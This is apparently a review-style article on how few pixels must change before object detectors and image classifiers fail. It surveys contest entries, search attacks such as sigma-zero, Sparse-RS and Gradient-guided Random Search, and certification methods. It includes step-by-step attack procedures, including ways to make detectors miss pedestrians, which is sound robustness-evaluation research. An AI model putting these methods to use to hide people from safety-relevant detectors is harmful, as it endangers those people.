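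An entry could earn at most 2 points per image on each detector, or about 8,000 over 1,000 images and four detectors. Liu and colleagues won with 3,761, ahead of 1,700 other teams. Their method changed the pixels to which the two known detectors responded most strongly, then repeated this on the altered image, because objects that were still detected at first were often missed after further changes. It joined the chosen pixels with thin lines to stay within ten regions. Attacking both known detectors together scored about 3,560 points, compared with about 2,500 and 2,600 for attacking only one. Adjusting the number of pixels to the difficulty of each image added the remaining 200 or so.

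Bao (2020), who came fourth, reports scores for each attack target in *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*. Out of a possible 2,000 points per detector, the entry earned 1,610 on YOLOv4 and 1,174 on Faster R-CNN, but only 356 on the two undisclosed detectors. The alterations worked mainly on the models Bao had used to design them. A detector that still finds people in images made to fool another detector may therefore miss them after a different small alteration. Measuring its smallest altered fraction requires searching for alterations that fool that particular detector.

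The most relevant figures come from the second-placed team's paper, *DPAttack* (Wu, Dai and Xia, 2020), which reports both the share of boxes that disappeared and the share of images in which every box disappeared. The team drew thin grids or star-like shapes inside the boxes each detector had found, and optimised the colours. The table compares the results for the simplest grid, with one horizontal and one vertical line per box, with the best result for each image from all the shapes they tried.

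| Detector and alteration | Average share of image changed | Reduction in boxes | Images with no boxes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, simplest grid | 0.45% | 81.4% | 75% |
| YOLOv4, best shape | 0.87% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, simplest grid | 0.55% | 60.5% | 15.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, best shape | 0.98% | 87.9% | 76.5% |

With the simplest grid, Faster R-CNN lost most of its boxes, but it lost all of them in fewer than one image in six. The same altered images can make it look fairly brittle or fairly robust, depending on what counts as a failure.

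The percentages of pixels changed are upper limits on the percentages that had to change, because Wu and colleagues fixed the shapes in advance and never tried removing unnecessary pixels from them. The percentages are also measured against the whole image. The lines lay inside the objects' boxes, so a larger percentage of each box must have changed.

Faster R-CNN was harder to fool than YOLOv4 in these tests, and the entrants disagree about why. Wu and colleagues say that each of Faster R-CNN's internal features depends on a smaller area of the image, so a local change disturbs fewer of them, and that the detector combines all the features in a region before it chooses a label. Bao attributes the difference to the number of candidate boxes an attack has to suppress. Faster R-CNN has more than 100,000, over ten times as many as YOLOv4. Bao's first attempt, which concentrated on the highest-scoring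 box, rarely succeeded.

Zhang, Wang and Ruan, who finished 17th, blame the threshold. The contest set it at 0.5 for YOLOv4 and 0.3 for Faster R-CNN, so an attack had to push the confidence of Faster R-CNN's boxes lower. In their test on 100 images, raising the limit on changed pixels earned them more points against Faster R-CNN but not against YOLOv4. All three explanations could be partly right, and they can't be separated using the contest results because the detectors differed in both design and threshold. Running both detectors at thresholds that produce the same number of false alarms would have shown how much of the difference remained.

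None of these results is about people in particular. According to *DetDak* (2020), the code release of the team that came seventh, the photographs contain 20 kinds of object.

### Hiding every object below a score of 0.9

The contest offered a bonus for changing fewer pixels. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues made a small pixel count an explicit aim of their search, TM-EVO. It keeps a set of 32 altered copies of an image and improves them over up to 400 rounds, favouring copies in which the objects' average confidence is low, few pixels have changed and the L2 distance is small. It also restores some of the changed pixels, and keeps the restored version if this doesn't undo the progress. The search stops when the detector gives no object in the image a score above 0.9.

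A comparison of TM-EVO with an earlier search, EvoAttack, used ten photographs, five of everyday scenes and five taken from cars, with DETR and Faster R-CNN as the detectors. Each run was repeated five times. Both searches always succeeded, but TM-EVO changed 60.8% fewer pixels on average. Ten images are too few to rank detectors, but the gap shows that a successful attack can change far more pixels than necessary. Measuring robustness by EvoAttack's pixel counts would have made both detectors look more than twice as robust as TM-EVO's counts did.

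The failure rule makes the pixel counts hard to apply to other tests. It is strict in requiring every object to disappear, but lenient in counting an object with a score of 0.89 as gone. If a street scene contains one pedestrian, whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.85, TM-EVO records a success. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report the pedestrian, and hiding that person from it might take many more pixels. A count obtained under the 0.9 rule is therefore an upper limit only on the minimum number of pixels needed under that rule.

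The denominator includes the boxes of all detected objects. In a scene with one pedestrian and a large bus, most of the pixels in the denominator come from the bus, so a change that covered half the pedestrian could count as a small fraction.

Changing fewer pixels didn't always reduce the L2 distance between the original and altered images. For DETR on the driving images, that distance was 10.2% larger with TM-EVO than with EvoAttack, while for Faster R-CNN it was 30.9% smaller on average. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues define a successful attack as one that hides objects people can normally identify, but they left it to later work to test whether people would notice the alterations.

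### Four kinds of failure on a screw detector

In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish between kinds of failure. The Danish Technological Institute is developing a robot that takes old laptops apart for repair and relies on a detector to find the screws. The paper's method, PROBE, searches for small image alterations that make the detector fail. Each alteration is a soft-edged coloured spot that could pass for a smudge or an uneven patch of light. The spot has a radius of 8 to 80 pixels and shifts the red, green and blue values by up to 48 levels out of 255.

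PROBE calculates a spot's size by multiplying the share of the image it covers by the strength of the change, where 1 is the strongest shift allowed. A spot that covers 1% of the image at full strength has a size of 0.01, and so does one that covers 2% at half strength. Unlike a pixel count, this gives a faint change less weight than a drastic one. However, readers can't recover the share of the image that changed from the size alone. Since the strength is never more than 1, that share must be at least as large as the reported size, but it could be much larger.

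A failure can take four forms. In a missed detection, the detector no longer reports the object. A misclassification puts the wrong label on a correctly placed box, while in a mislocalisation the label is right but the box has shifted. In an ambiguous detection, the detector produces conflicting results for the same place. Isaku and colleagues tested three YOLO detectors, trained on different sets of images. For each image, PROBE produced 40 alterations that traded off size against damage, and the process ran ten times.

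| Detector's training images | Alterations that caused a failure | Size of those alterations | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 0.0112 | Misclassification |
| Screws and non-screw objects | 23.3% | 0.0135 | Misclassification |
| Screws in fixtures added | 10.4% | 0.0039 | Mislocalisation |

Missed detections were rare. For the detector trained only on black screws, the 40 alterations of an image produced about seven misclassifications on average and fewer than one missed detection. If only missed detections counted, its failure rate would therefore drop from 26.3% to below 2.5%. Navaratnarajah and colleagues found instead that removing an object was much easier than changing its label. The objects may explain part of this difference, since an empty screw hole looks much more like a screw than a dog looks like a person. The alterations also differed, and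 PROBE's faint spots may be enough to change a close decision between two labels without making the detector miss the object.

A more serious problem for ranking detectors is that the table supports opposite conclusions about one of them. Isaku and colleagues call the detector trained with fixtures the most robust because it failed under the fewest alterations. But the alterations that made it fail were about a third as large as those for the other two, so judged by their size, it looks the most brittle. Both can be true if the detector resists most alterations but has a few weak spots, which a measure based on the smallest alteration would find. The comparison doesn't settle which detector is most robust, since each was tested on images from its own training data and the sizes come only from successful alterations.

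Even when the detectors didn't fail, their ranking depended on what the test measured. Among harmless alterations, 17.8% changed the confidence by more than 0.05 for the detector trained on black screws, compared with 9.8% for the one trained on screws and non-screw objects. For the overlap between the box and the object, the figures were 10.5% and 17.5%. The detector trained on black screws is therefore closer to failing if failure means a low score, but not if it means a misplaced box.

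PROBE also shows how much the search contributes by testing random spots drawn from the same range of positions, sizes and colours. These caused failures in 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% of attempts, and the ones that succeeded were larger. But all of this evidence comes from screws in one workshop, so it doesn't directly show how detectors handle people.

### Two tests that use only people

The contest, TM-EVO and PROBE either mix people with other objects or leave them out, but Xu and colleagues study only people. They trained a recent YOLO model further on two collections of outdoor images, BDD100K and EventPed, and then tried to hide the pedestrians from it. BDD100K contains images taken from cars in varied weather and light, and EventPed contains daytime and night-time scenes in which something often blocks part of the person. A pedestrian counts as lost when no "person" box overlaps the true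 box by at least 0.5, and an image counts as a failure if the detector loses at least one pedestrian.

They use this last rule, the easier goal of losing any one pedestrian, only in their experiments. They first define an image's difficulty as the effort needed to suppress all the pedestrians in it. The two rules agree when an image has a single pedestrian but can give very different measures of difficulty for a crowd, as the example with three pedestrians showed.

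Xu and colleagues tested whether they could predict, before attacking an image, how many steps the attack would need. They computed the margin-based estimate for every detected person and assigned each image the estimate for its easiest target. Then they ran two attacks for up to 500 steps and recorded the step at which the first pedestrian was no longer detected. For one attack, ranking the images by estimate matched ranking them by steps almost perfectly on BDD100K, with a correlation of 0.975, and nearly as well on EventPed, with 0.922 (1 would mean identical order). For the other attack, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701. Its correlation on BDD100K fell from 0.74 for images with one pedestrian to 0.50 for images with three. Xu and colleagues suggest that the easiest target's estimate is not enough to predict the effort when several people's boxes interact.

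The attacks succeeded after one step on the easiest images and after more than a hundred on the hardest. If pixel counts vary as widely from person to person, an average s(x) would be a poor guide to any particular pedestrian, and a report ought to show the whole distribution. Whether they vary that much is still a guess, because the study measures computing effort rather than the number of pixels that have to change, and its attacks limited the L2 distance, so they could change every pixel slightly.

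The test by Zhang and colleagues, in which DETR missed nearly all of 1,000 people, comes closer to the measure. It divides the number of changed pixels by the person's own area and treats the person as lost if no box matches them, whatever happens to other objects. But it fixes the budget at 5% of that area and counts how many people disappear. This shows that s(x), as a share of the person's area, is at most 5% for most of them, but not whether it is 4% or 0.4%. A search that kept shrinking each successful alteration, under the same failure rule, would narrow this down.

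### Why tests of detectors are hard to compare

Winter and colleagues reviewed dozens of attacks on detectors and concluded that comparing the published results is almost impossible. Researchers use different images and detectors, and each group defines success to suit its own attack. One attack succeeds when the detector gives an object a particular wrong label. An attack that shifts boxes succeeds only if the correct box disappears and a misplaced box with the same label replaces it. Papers also use the same Greek letter for the limit on the size of the alteration, but define that limit differently. In one method, it is the most that any pixel value may change in total. In another, it applies to each step of the search, so the total change can be larger. In a third, setting the limit to 5 produced a change of 7.

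Winter and colleagues propose a common test for attacks that alter the digital image without adding a patch, using the same detectors, photographs and overlap limit of 0.5 throughout. The usual measure of a detector's performance, mean average precision (mAP), combines how many objects it finds with how many false boxes it draws, and averages over the classes. They add two measures. The first repeats the calculation with all labels treated as the same, to show whether the detector still locates objects. The second is the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly. For YOLOv3, the three measures fell by very different amounts under three attacks designed on that detector.

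| Attack and its aim | Fall in mAP | Fall in location measure | Fall in correctly labelled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, changes labels | 74.5% | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| OSFD, causes any error | 91.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| PhantomSponges, adds false boxes | 16.0% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

The 74.5% fall under EBAD came mainly from wrong labels, and the detector could still locate most objects. The first column alone therefore gives little information about missed pedestrians. The two new measures help, but neither isolates missed people. False boxes lower the location measure even if the detector finds everyone. The share of correctly labelled objects is calculated over all real objects, so it falls both when the detector misses an object and when it mislabels one. The simplest measure here would be the share of people who still have a matching "person" box, but the benchmark does not give separate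 results for people.

Software details can matter as much as the definition of failure. Winter and colleagues tried an older attack, TOG, on two implementations of YOLOv3. The version of TOG that makes objects vanish reduced mAP from 78.7% to 17.2% on the implementation it was written for, but only from 75.8% to 66.9% on the other. Another attack, AFOG, resizes each image before altering it. DETR's mAP was 13.2% on the altered images at that size, but 66.6% once the researchers had scaled them back to their original size. An alteration that seems to defeat a detector may therefore defeat only one implementation of it, at one image size. Anyone who reports a smallest altered fraction needs to say which software produced it and at what stage the pixels changed.

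The benchmark doesn't yet offer a common test for the smallest fraction of an image that must change before a model misses a person. It includes no attack designed only to make a model miss objects, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with published code. It also measures changes by their L2 distance and estimated visibility, not by the number of pixels changed.

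## Searching for the smallest alteration

Scoring a model by its smallest altered fraction requires finding the smallest alteration that makes it fail, and no practical method is certain to find it. Researchers developed most of the search methods on image classifiers, and the published results cover objects in general rather than just people.

### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

Each CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. Suppose a changed pixel can take only eight colours, with its red, green and blue values each set to the minimum or maximum. Changing one pixel then allows about 8,192 alterations, which are easy to test exhaustively, but changing 20 pixels allows about 6 × 10^59, which is far too many to test.

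| Pixels changed | Ways to choose them | Alterations with eight colours per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 2 | 523,776 | 33.5 million |
| 3 | 178 million | 91 billion |
| 20 | 5.5 × 10^41 | 6.3 × 10^59 |

In a very small image of about 1,000 pixels, testing every set of 20 pixels (2% of the image) with just one colouring each would take about 10^25 years at a billion images per second.

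A cleverer algorithm might avoid testing every possible alteration, but probably not in every case. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, for basic neural networks, deciding whether changing at most k inputs can flip the output is NP-complete. This means that a fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof uses one of those problems, which is to find the smallest number of junctions on a road map that need a guard if every road must have a guard at one end or the other. One can build a network with an input for each junction that outputs "yes" only when every road is guarded. Starting with no guards, the fewest inputs that must change to get a "yes" is the fewest guards needed. The result concerns the worst case, so the minimum for a particular photograph could still be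 easy to find.

In practice, testers rely on searches that may miss the smallest alteration, so any pixel count a search finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Robust accuracy at a budget of k pixels is the share of images on which a model stays correct against every alteration tried within that budget. It is also an upper bound, because a perfect search could only lower it. A weak search can therefore overstate both figures and make a brittle model look robust. A lower bound on either figure requires a proof.

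Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) show in *σ-zero* how large the effect can be. They ran several searches on one CIFAR-10 classifier and recorded how many of each picture's 3,072 channel values had to change.

| Search | Median number of values changed | Share of all values |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | 90 | 2.9% |
| PDPGD | 63 | 2.1% |
| FMN | 26 | 0.85% |
| BBadv | 16 | 0.52% |
| σ-zero | 11 | 0.36% |

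The classifier looks eight times as robust under the first search as under the last. Since a pixel has three values, a median of 11 changed values corresponds to a median of between 4 and 11 changed pixels. A detector's measured robustness also depends on the search, as TM-EVO showed by finding alterations 60.8% smaller than an earlier search had.

Sometimes an attack's results show that its search missed something. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited the sum of all changes to an image (the L1 distance), then added a second limit on how far any single value could move. The second limit only removes options, so a perfect search could never do better with it. Yet adding it raised one attack's success rate on an ImageNet classifier from 63.50% to 67.25%, so without it the attack must have missed alterations that would have worked.

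### Why a full change of one pixel defeats the gradient

Many searches use the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's output changes with a small change in each pixel value. For a classifier, the relevant output is the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier is wrong when the margin is below zero.

The gradient is a good guide when values move only slightly, as they do under an L-infinity limit. A search that counts pixels may turn a black pixel white, and the slope measured at black need not hold all the way. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the error. With values scaled from 0 to 1, let v be the change to a pixel's colour, g the gradient for that pixel and λ a limit on how quickly the gradient itself varies as the colour changes. The true change in the margin, Δm, then satisfies

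|Δm − g · v| ≤ λ|v|² / 2.

For example, a grey pixel might have a value of 0.2, a gradient of −1.5 and a λ of 4. Raising the value by 0.01 should lower the margin by 0.015, with an error of at most 0.0002. Raising it by 0.8, to white, should lower the margin by 1.2, but the error can be as large as 1.28, so the margin could fall by more than twice the predicted amount or even rise. The possible error grows with the square of the change, so a change 80 times as large allows an error 6,400 times as large.

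Such errors do occur. The paper examined attacks in progress on two ImageNet classifiers that had been hardened against small changes to every pixel. Based on the gradient, changing one of the 0.1% of unchanged pixels with the largest predicted effect should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. Instead, it raised the margin by an average of 0.02 on one classifier and 0.05 on the other, moving the attack further from success.

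### Greedy choices and flat boundaries

Papernot and colleagues' saliency method is greedy, meaning that it changes the pixels that the gradient ranks highest and never undoes a change. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tested a version of it on two ordinary classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers usually resize to 224 by 224 pixels. The search could change at most 50 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.1%. The classifiers still labelled 57.4% and 60.4% of the images correctly after the greedy search, but only 1.8% and 4.2% after a random search that had the same limit and didn't use the gradient.

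SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, uses the fact that, near a given image, the boundary between the images a classifier labels correctly and those it gets wrong is often almost flat. The method first runs an L2 attack to find a nearby point on the boundary, and treats the boundary there as a flat plane. It then changes one channel value at a time until the image reaches the plane, starting with the value that moves the image towards it fastest and going on to the next fastest when a value reaches the end of its range. Real boundaries curve, so the label may not have changed by then. If it hasn't, the method fits a new plane and starts again from the altered image.

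On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed 2.4 times fewer pixels than the saliency method and ran 15.5 times faster. But it minimises the L1 distance, which is the total change, rather than the number of values changed, and the two can disagree even when the boundary really is flat. Suppose the image must move 3 units to reach the plane. One value moves it 5 units per unit of change but can rise only from 0.9 to 1, and another moves it 3 units per unit of change and can rise from 0 to 1. SparseFool raises the first value to 1, which moves the image 0.5 units, and gets the remaining 2.5 from the second. It has changed two values, by 0.93 in total. Raising only the second value, by 1, would also have reached the plane, with a slightly larger total change but only one value changed.

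### A smooth substitute for the count

A count is awkward to minimise because it gives a search no slope to follow. A value that has moved by 0.5 counts as one change, and so does a value that has moved by 0.4, so moving it back part of the way brings no reward. Cinà and colleagues replace the count with a smooth sum. A value that has changed by d contributes

d² / (d² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91 and a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996. Large changes count almost fully, and the slope at small changes pulls them back towards zero.

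Their method, σ-zero, adds this sum, divided by the number of values in the image, to a penalty that applies while the classifier is still right. At each step it follows the gradient of the total, brings the values back into the permitted range and cancels every change smaller than a cut-off. The cut-off starts at 0.3. It rises when the altered image fools the classifier, which removes more changes, and falls when it doesn't. After 1,000 steps, the method returns the successful alteration with the fewest changed values. The cut-off is essential because without it the method changes every value a little.

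On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the median alteration found by σ-zero changed 5 of 150,528 values, or 0.003%. The nearest competitor, BBadv, changed 7 and took 232 seconds per image, compared with about one second for σ-zero.

### Minimum counts and fixed budgets

SparseFool and σ-zero search for the fewest changes that make the model fail on each image, which gives an estimate of s(x) for every image. Other methods search for any change within a fixed budget, such as 20 pixels, that makes the model fail. They give the robust accuracy at that budget, which would be the share of images whose s(x) is above the budget if the search were perfect.

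A tester can estimate the smallest alteration by repeating a fixed-budget search with different budgets. If the search succeeds with 200 pixels, the tester can try 100, then 50 if that succeeds or 150 if it fails, and keep the smallest success. Failure at 100 doesn't prove that 100 is too few, so the result is still an upper bound on the number of pixels needed. A fixed budget also simplifies each search, which can use all the allowed pixels from the start instead of balancing fewer changes against a better chance of success.

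Published comparisons disagree about which kind of method finds more failures at a given budget. Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero beat three fixed-budget methods in 17 of 18 comparisons. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, with a budget of 20 pixels on nine hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images correctly labelled, against 5% to 14% for a group of fixed-budget methods. The results probably differ partly because Cinà and colleagues made every method count channel values, whereas the later paper counted pixels. Under a pixel budget, changing all three values of a pixel counts the same as changing one, and σ-zero isn't designed to take advantage of that. The fixed-budget methods also ran for more steps in the later tests.

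### Gradient steps and random swaps

The main gradient method for a fixed budget is sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), from *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024). It gives every pixel a proposed colour change and a separate priority score, and changes only the k pixels with the highest scores. At each step, it uses the gradient to adjust both the colour changes and the scores, then selects the top k again. Small adjustments to the scores often leave the selection unchanged. If the selection stays the same for three steps and the classifier is still right, the method draws new scores at random.

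The search has two variants. The projected one updates the colours of only the selected pixels, so it refines the current selection. The unprojected one updates colours across the whole image, so a pixel selected later already has a useful colour. Neither variant is better on every model.

Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, needs only the classifier's output values. It starts by changing k random pixels, each to one of the eight extreme colours. At every step it restores some of them, changes the same number of other random pixels, and runs the classifier on the result. It keeps the swap if the margin has fallen and otherwise undoes it. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search proceeds. By changing 150 pixels, or 0.3% of the image, Sparse-RS fooled one ordinary ImageNet classifier on every image the classifier had originally labelled correctly, after a median of 25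 attempts.

A search needs far fewer steps if it keeps only the swaps that help, as a simplified calculation in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows. The calculation assumes that 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and that an alteration of 20 pixels works if at least ten of them are helpful. A random set of 20 works with a probability of at most 1.4 × 10^−8, so a search that moved at random from set to set would need about 70 million steps. A search that keeps a swap only when it raises the number of helpful pixels needs about 300, because it can collect them one at a time. The first takes about 20 steps on average and the tenth about 45.

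Each method does badly on some models. Zhong and Liu let each attack change up to 600 pixels (1.2% of the image) against a traffic-sign classifier trained to resist PGD0, an older gradient attack. Random search left 37.6% of the images correctly labelled and sPGD left none. On other models, random search was the stronger attack. Zhong and Liu therefore combined both variants of sPGD with random search in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, which has become the standard test for pixel budgets. Each of the three attacks gets 10,000 steps, and the classifier fails on an image if any of them succeeds.

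### Training a model against one attack

The most instructive disagreements come from models trained on attacked images. In this method, called adversarial training, developers alter the training images with an attack and teach the model to label them correctly. The table shows CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way and then tested with 20 changed pixels, or 1.95% of the picture. TRADES is a form of training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack.

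| Attack used in training | Correct under that attack | Correct under the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 56.0% | 2.4% |
| PGD0, with TRADES | 61.1% | 4.5% |
| sPGD, one step | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| sPGD, 20 steps (sAT) | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| sPGD, 20 steps, with TRADES (sTRADES) | 81.7% | 61.7% |

The third row comes from *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, in which Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) used a one-step attack to reduce the computation this kind of training needs. Their model labelled only 77.5% of untouched pictures correctly and did better on attacked ones. It had learned to handle the particular changes that the one-step attack makes, and it also withstood weaker versions of them. The ensemble changed quite different pixels, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack had been choosing the wrong ones.

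The two models in the last rows, sAT and sTRADES, are robust, but much less so than tests with sPGD, the attack used to train them, suggest. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* retested them on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, and they still labelled 75% to 84% correctly under sPGD. Under random search, sAT labelled only 35% correctly and sTRADES 61%. A developer who tested sAT only with sPGD would therefore have reported more than twice the robustness found by random search, and the true figure may be lower still because random search can also miss successful attacks.

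The paper also examined why sPGD fails here. On both models, pixels that the gradient ranked as more damaging tended to do less damage. sPGD follows the gradient at every step, so it tends to choose less damaging pixels. Random search avoids this problem because it doesn't use the gradient. The misleading gradient seems to be a side effect of the training, which rewards a model whenever the attack fails, including when the gradient causes the failure.

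### Gradient-guided Random Search

The same paper, from November 2026, introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to choose candidate swaps and the measured margin to decide whether to keep them.

1. Choose k pixels at random, give them random colours, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Set the number of pixels to swap. It starts at 80% of k and halves at fixed points until it reaches one.
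3. For each unchanged pixel, use the gradient to predict how far the margin would fall if the pixel took its most damaging colour. Draw the pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for large predicted falls.
4. For each changed pixel, estimate how much it is contributing. Draw the pixels to restore at random, with a stronger preference for small contributions.
5. Set each colour value of the added pixels to its minimum or maximum, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
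6. Run the classifier. If the margin has fallen, keep the swap and compute the next one from the new gradient. If not, undo it and avoid proposing the same pixels again until some swap succeeds or too few other pixels remain.
7. Stop when the classifier makes an error or after 10,000 steps.

In steps 3 and 4, a pixel whose estimate is z standard deviations above the average is drawn with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where a higher T means a weaker preference for pixels with high estimates. GRS uses a T of 4 for additions, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals, T is 1, which makes such a pixel 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as an average one.

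These settings reflect how reliable the gradient was for each task. On four hardened ImageNet classifiers, the estimated contributions of changed pixels had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with their true contributions. The predicted effects of new pixels had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12 with their true effects. The gradient was moderately useful for choosing colours. On the same nine hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers as before, the colour it suggested was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

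Keeping only helpful swaps mattered far more than any other part of the design. When GRS accepted every swap, the share of images still labelled correctly rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. In an earlier version of the method, replacing the suggested colours with random ones raised that share by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

The main evaluation covered 18 settings: 13 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, and five ImageNet models with a budget of 50 pixels. In 17 of them, GRS did at least as well as the best single method in the ensemble and was at most one point worse than the whole ensemble. The exception was a CIFAR-10 classifier hardened against L2 changes, on which GRS left 6.4% of images correctly labelled and the ensemble left 4.7%. GRS's advantage was statistically significant in eight settings. GRS was also faster, taking 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with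 527 to 699 seconds for the three methods in the ensemble.

It remains unexplained why GRS left 3.4 points fewer images correctly labelled than random search did on sTRADES, where the gradient is misleading and the suggested colours are no better than chance.

### How many pixels current classifiers withstand

The next table gives robust accuracies for CIFAR-10. Pictures that a classifier got wrong before any change count as failures. The nine hardened models come from the public collection RobustBench, and their developers trained them to resist small L-infinity or L2 changes.

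| Classifier | Pixels changed | sPGD, better variant | Random search | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 (0.49%) | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary | 10 (0.98%) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Nine hardened models | 20 (1.95%) | 5.8–15.4% | 5.8–18.2% | 4.7–13.7% | 3.1–11.8% |
| sAT | 20 (1.95%) | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| sTRADES | 20 (1.95%) | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

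Training against few-pixel attacks clearly helps, although measuring the gain with the same attack used in training exaggerates it. The training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Zhong and Liu measured 84.5% for sAT and 89.8% for sTRADES, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary model. It also works on larger images. Under the ensemble with 600 changed pixels, an ordinary traffic-sign classifier was right on 0.3% of images, and one trained with sPGD was right on 85.4%.

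For ImageNet, the most informative figure is the share of images that survived both GRS and the ensemble, because one success by any method proves that a model can fail.

| ImageNet classifier | 20 pixels (0.04%) | 50 pixels (0.10%) | 100 pixels (0.20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Hardened ResNet-18 (Salman) | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Hardened ResNet-50 (Salman) | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
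| Hardened ResNet-50 (Wong) | 14.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Hardened XCiT-S12 | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

GRS alone left between 0.5 and 3.4 points more. XCiT, a transformer, was the most robust model at every budget, but changing a thousandth of its input still made it fail on about three-quarters of the images. XCiT and the other hardened models were trained against L-infinity changes. At 20 pixels, that training gave the three hardened ResNets in the table little or no advantage over the ordinary ResNet.

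Results at several budgets also give an estimate of the median s(x). Against an earlier version of GRS, sAT stayed correct on 71.2% of pictures with 5 changed pixels, 57.3% with 10, 45.9% with 15 and 19.7% with 30. With 15 changed pixels, sAT was wrong on more than half of the pictures, so its median s(x) is at most 15 / 1,024, or 1.5%. One of the models hardened against L-infinity changes was wrong on more than half with only 5 changed pixels, so its median is at most 0.5%.

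These figures would probably fall further with more searching. Running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered the robust accuracy of sAT from 34.2% to 32.1%, and that of sTRADES from 58.0% to 55.3%. Running it twice from different random starts had nearly the same effect. On both models, GRS and the ensemble each succeeded on dozens of pictures where the other failed.

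The paper tests only classifiers. To apply the same search to a person detector, a tester would need to replace the margin with a measure of how close the detector is to losing the person. One option is to add up the amounts by which the scores of all boxes matching the person exceed the confidence threshold. This sum would fall when a swap suppresses even one of those boxes, and it reaches zero only when no matching box is left. The highest matching score minus the threshold is a simpler measure, but it can miss partial progress. If two boxes tie for the highest score, suppressing one leaves the measure unchanged, and a search that accepts only improvements would discard the swap. Bao met a related difficulty in the 2020 contest, where concentrating on the highest-scoring box rarely worked.

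## Proving that no smaller alteration works

A search that fails to fool a model by changing 5 pixels may have missed an alteration that works. A certificate proves, for one image, that no change of up to r pixels, to any values, alters the model's output. In an image of N pixels, s(x) is then at least (r + 1) / N and at most the smallest fraction at which a search has succeeded. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, a certificate for 5 pixels and a successful attack with 9 put s(x) between 0.77% and 1.15%. Over a set of test images, the share with a certificate for k pixels is a lower bound on robust accuracy, which a search can't provide.

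### Checking every set of pixels

The most direct proof is to try every set of pixels. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that tests each pixel alone over a grid of brightness values, then every pair, then every set of three. Each round that leaves the label unchanged raises the lower bound on the smallest alteration by one pixel. To get an upper bound, the tool combines the most damaging changes until the label flips, then drops the unnecessary ones. A user can stop the tool at any time and still have both bounds.

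On 5,300 digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the average robustness was 2.1 pixels, about 1% of the image. Testing only single pixels had already given an estimate of 1.97. The network's output could dip between two brightness values on the grid, so the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how fast the output can change and the grid is fine enough for that limit.

The number of sets soon makes this unworkable, since a digit of 784 pixels has 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, avoid most of this work by checking larger blocks. If the label stays the same however the pixels in a block of 34 change, it also stays the same for every set of four pixels inside that block. The task is then to find a small collection of blocks that contains every set of four somewhere. With seven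 pixels and a budget of two, for example, seven blocks of three pixels can cover all 21 pairs:

123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345, 367.

To check a block, a verifier calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron in the network could take. This gives a lower limit on the correct label's margin over the others. The calculated ranges can be too wide but never too narrow, so a positive limit proves the block safe. A negative limit is inconclusive, and the program, CoVerD, then splits the block into smaller ones. If it gets down to blocks of four pixels, it passes them to a slower solver that gives an exact answer.

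Larger blocks mean fewer checks, but each block is less likely to pass. In one run on a digit with a budget of four pixels, CoVerD could have used 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels, but only about 66% of blocks that size passed the check. It selected 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels, of which about 94% passed. The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and didn't require the exact solver. CoVerD also proved some images safe against six changed pixels within 42 minutes.

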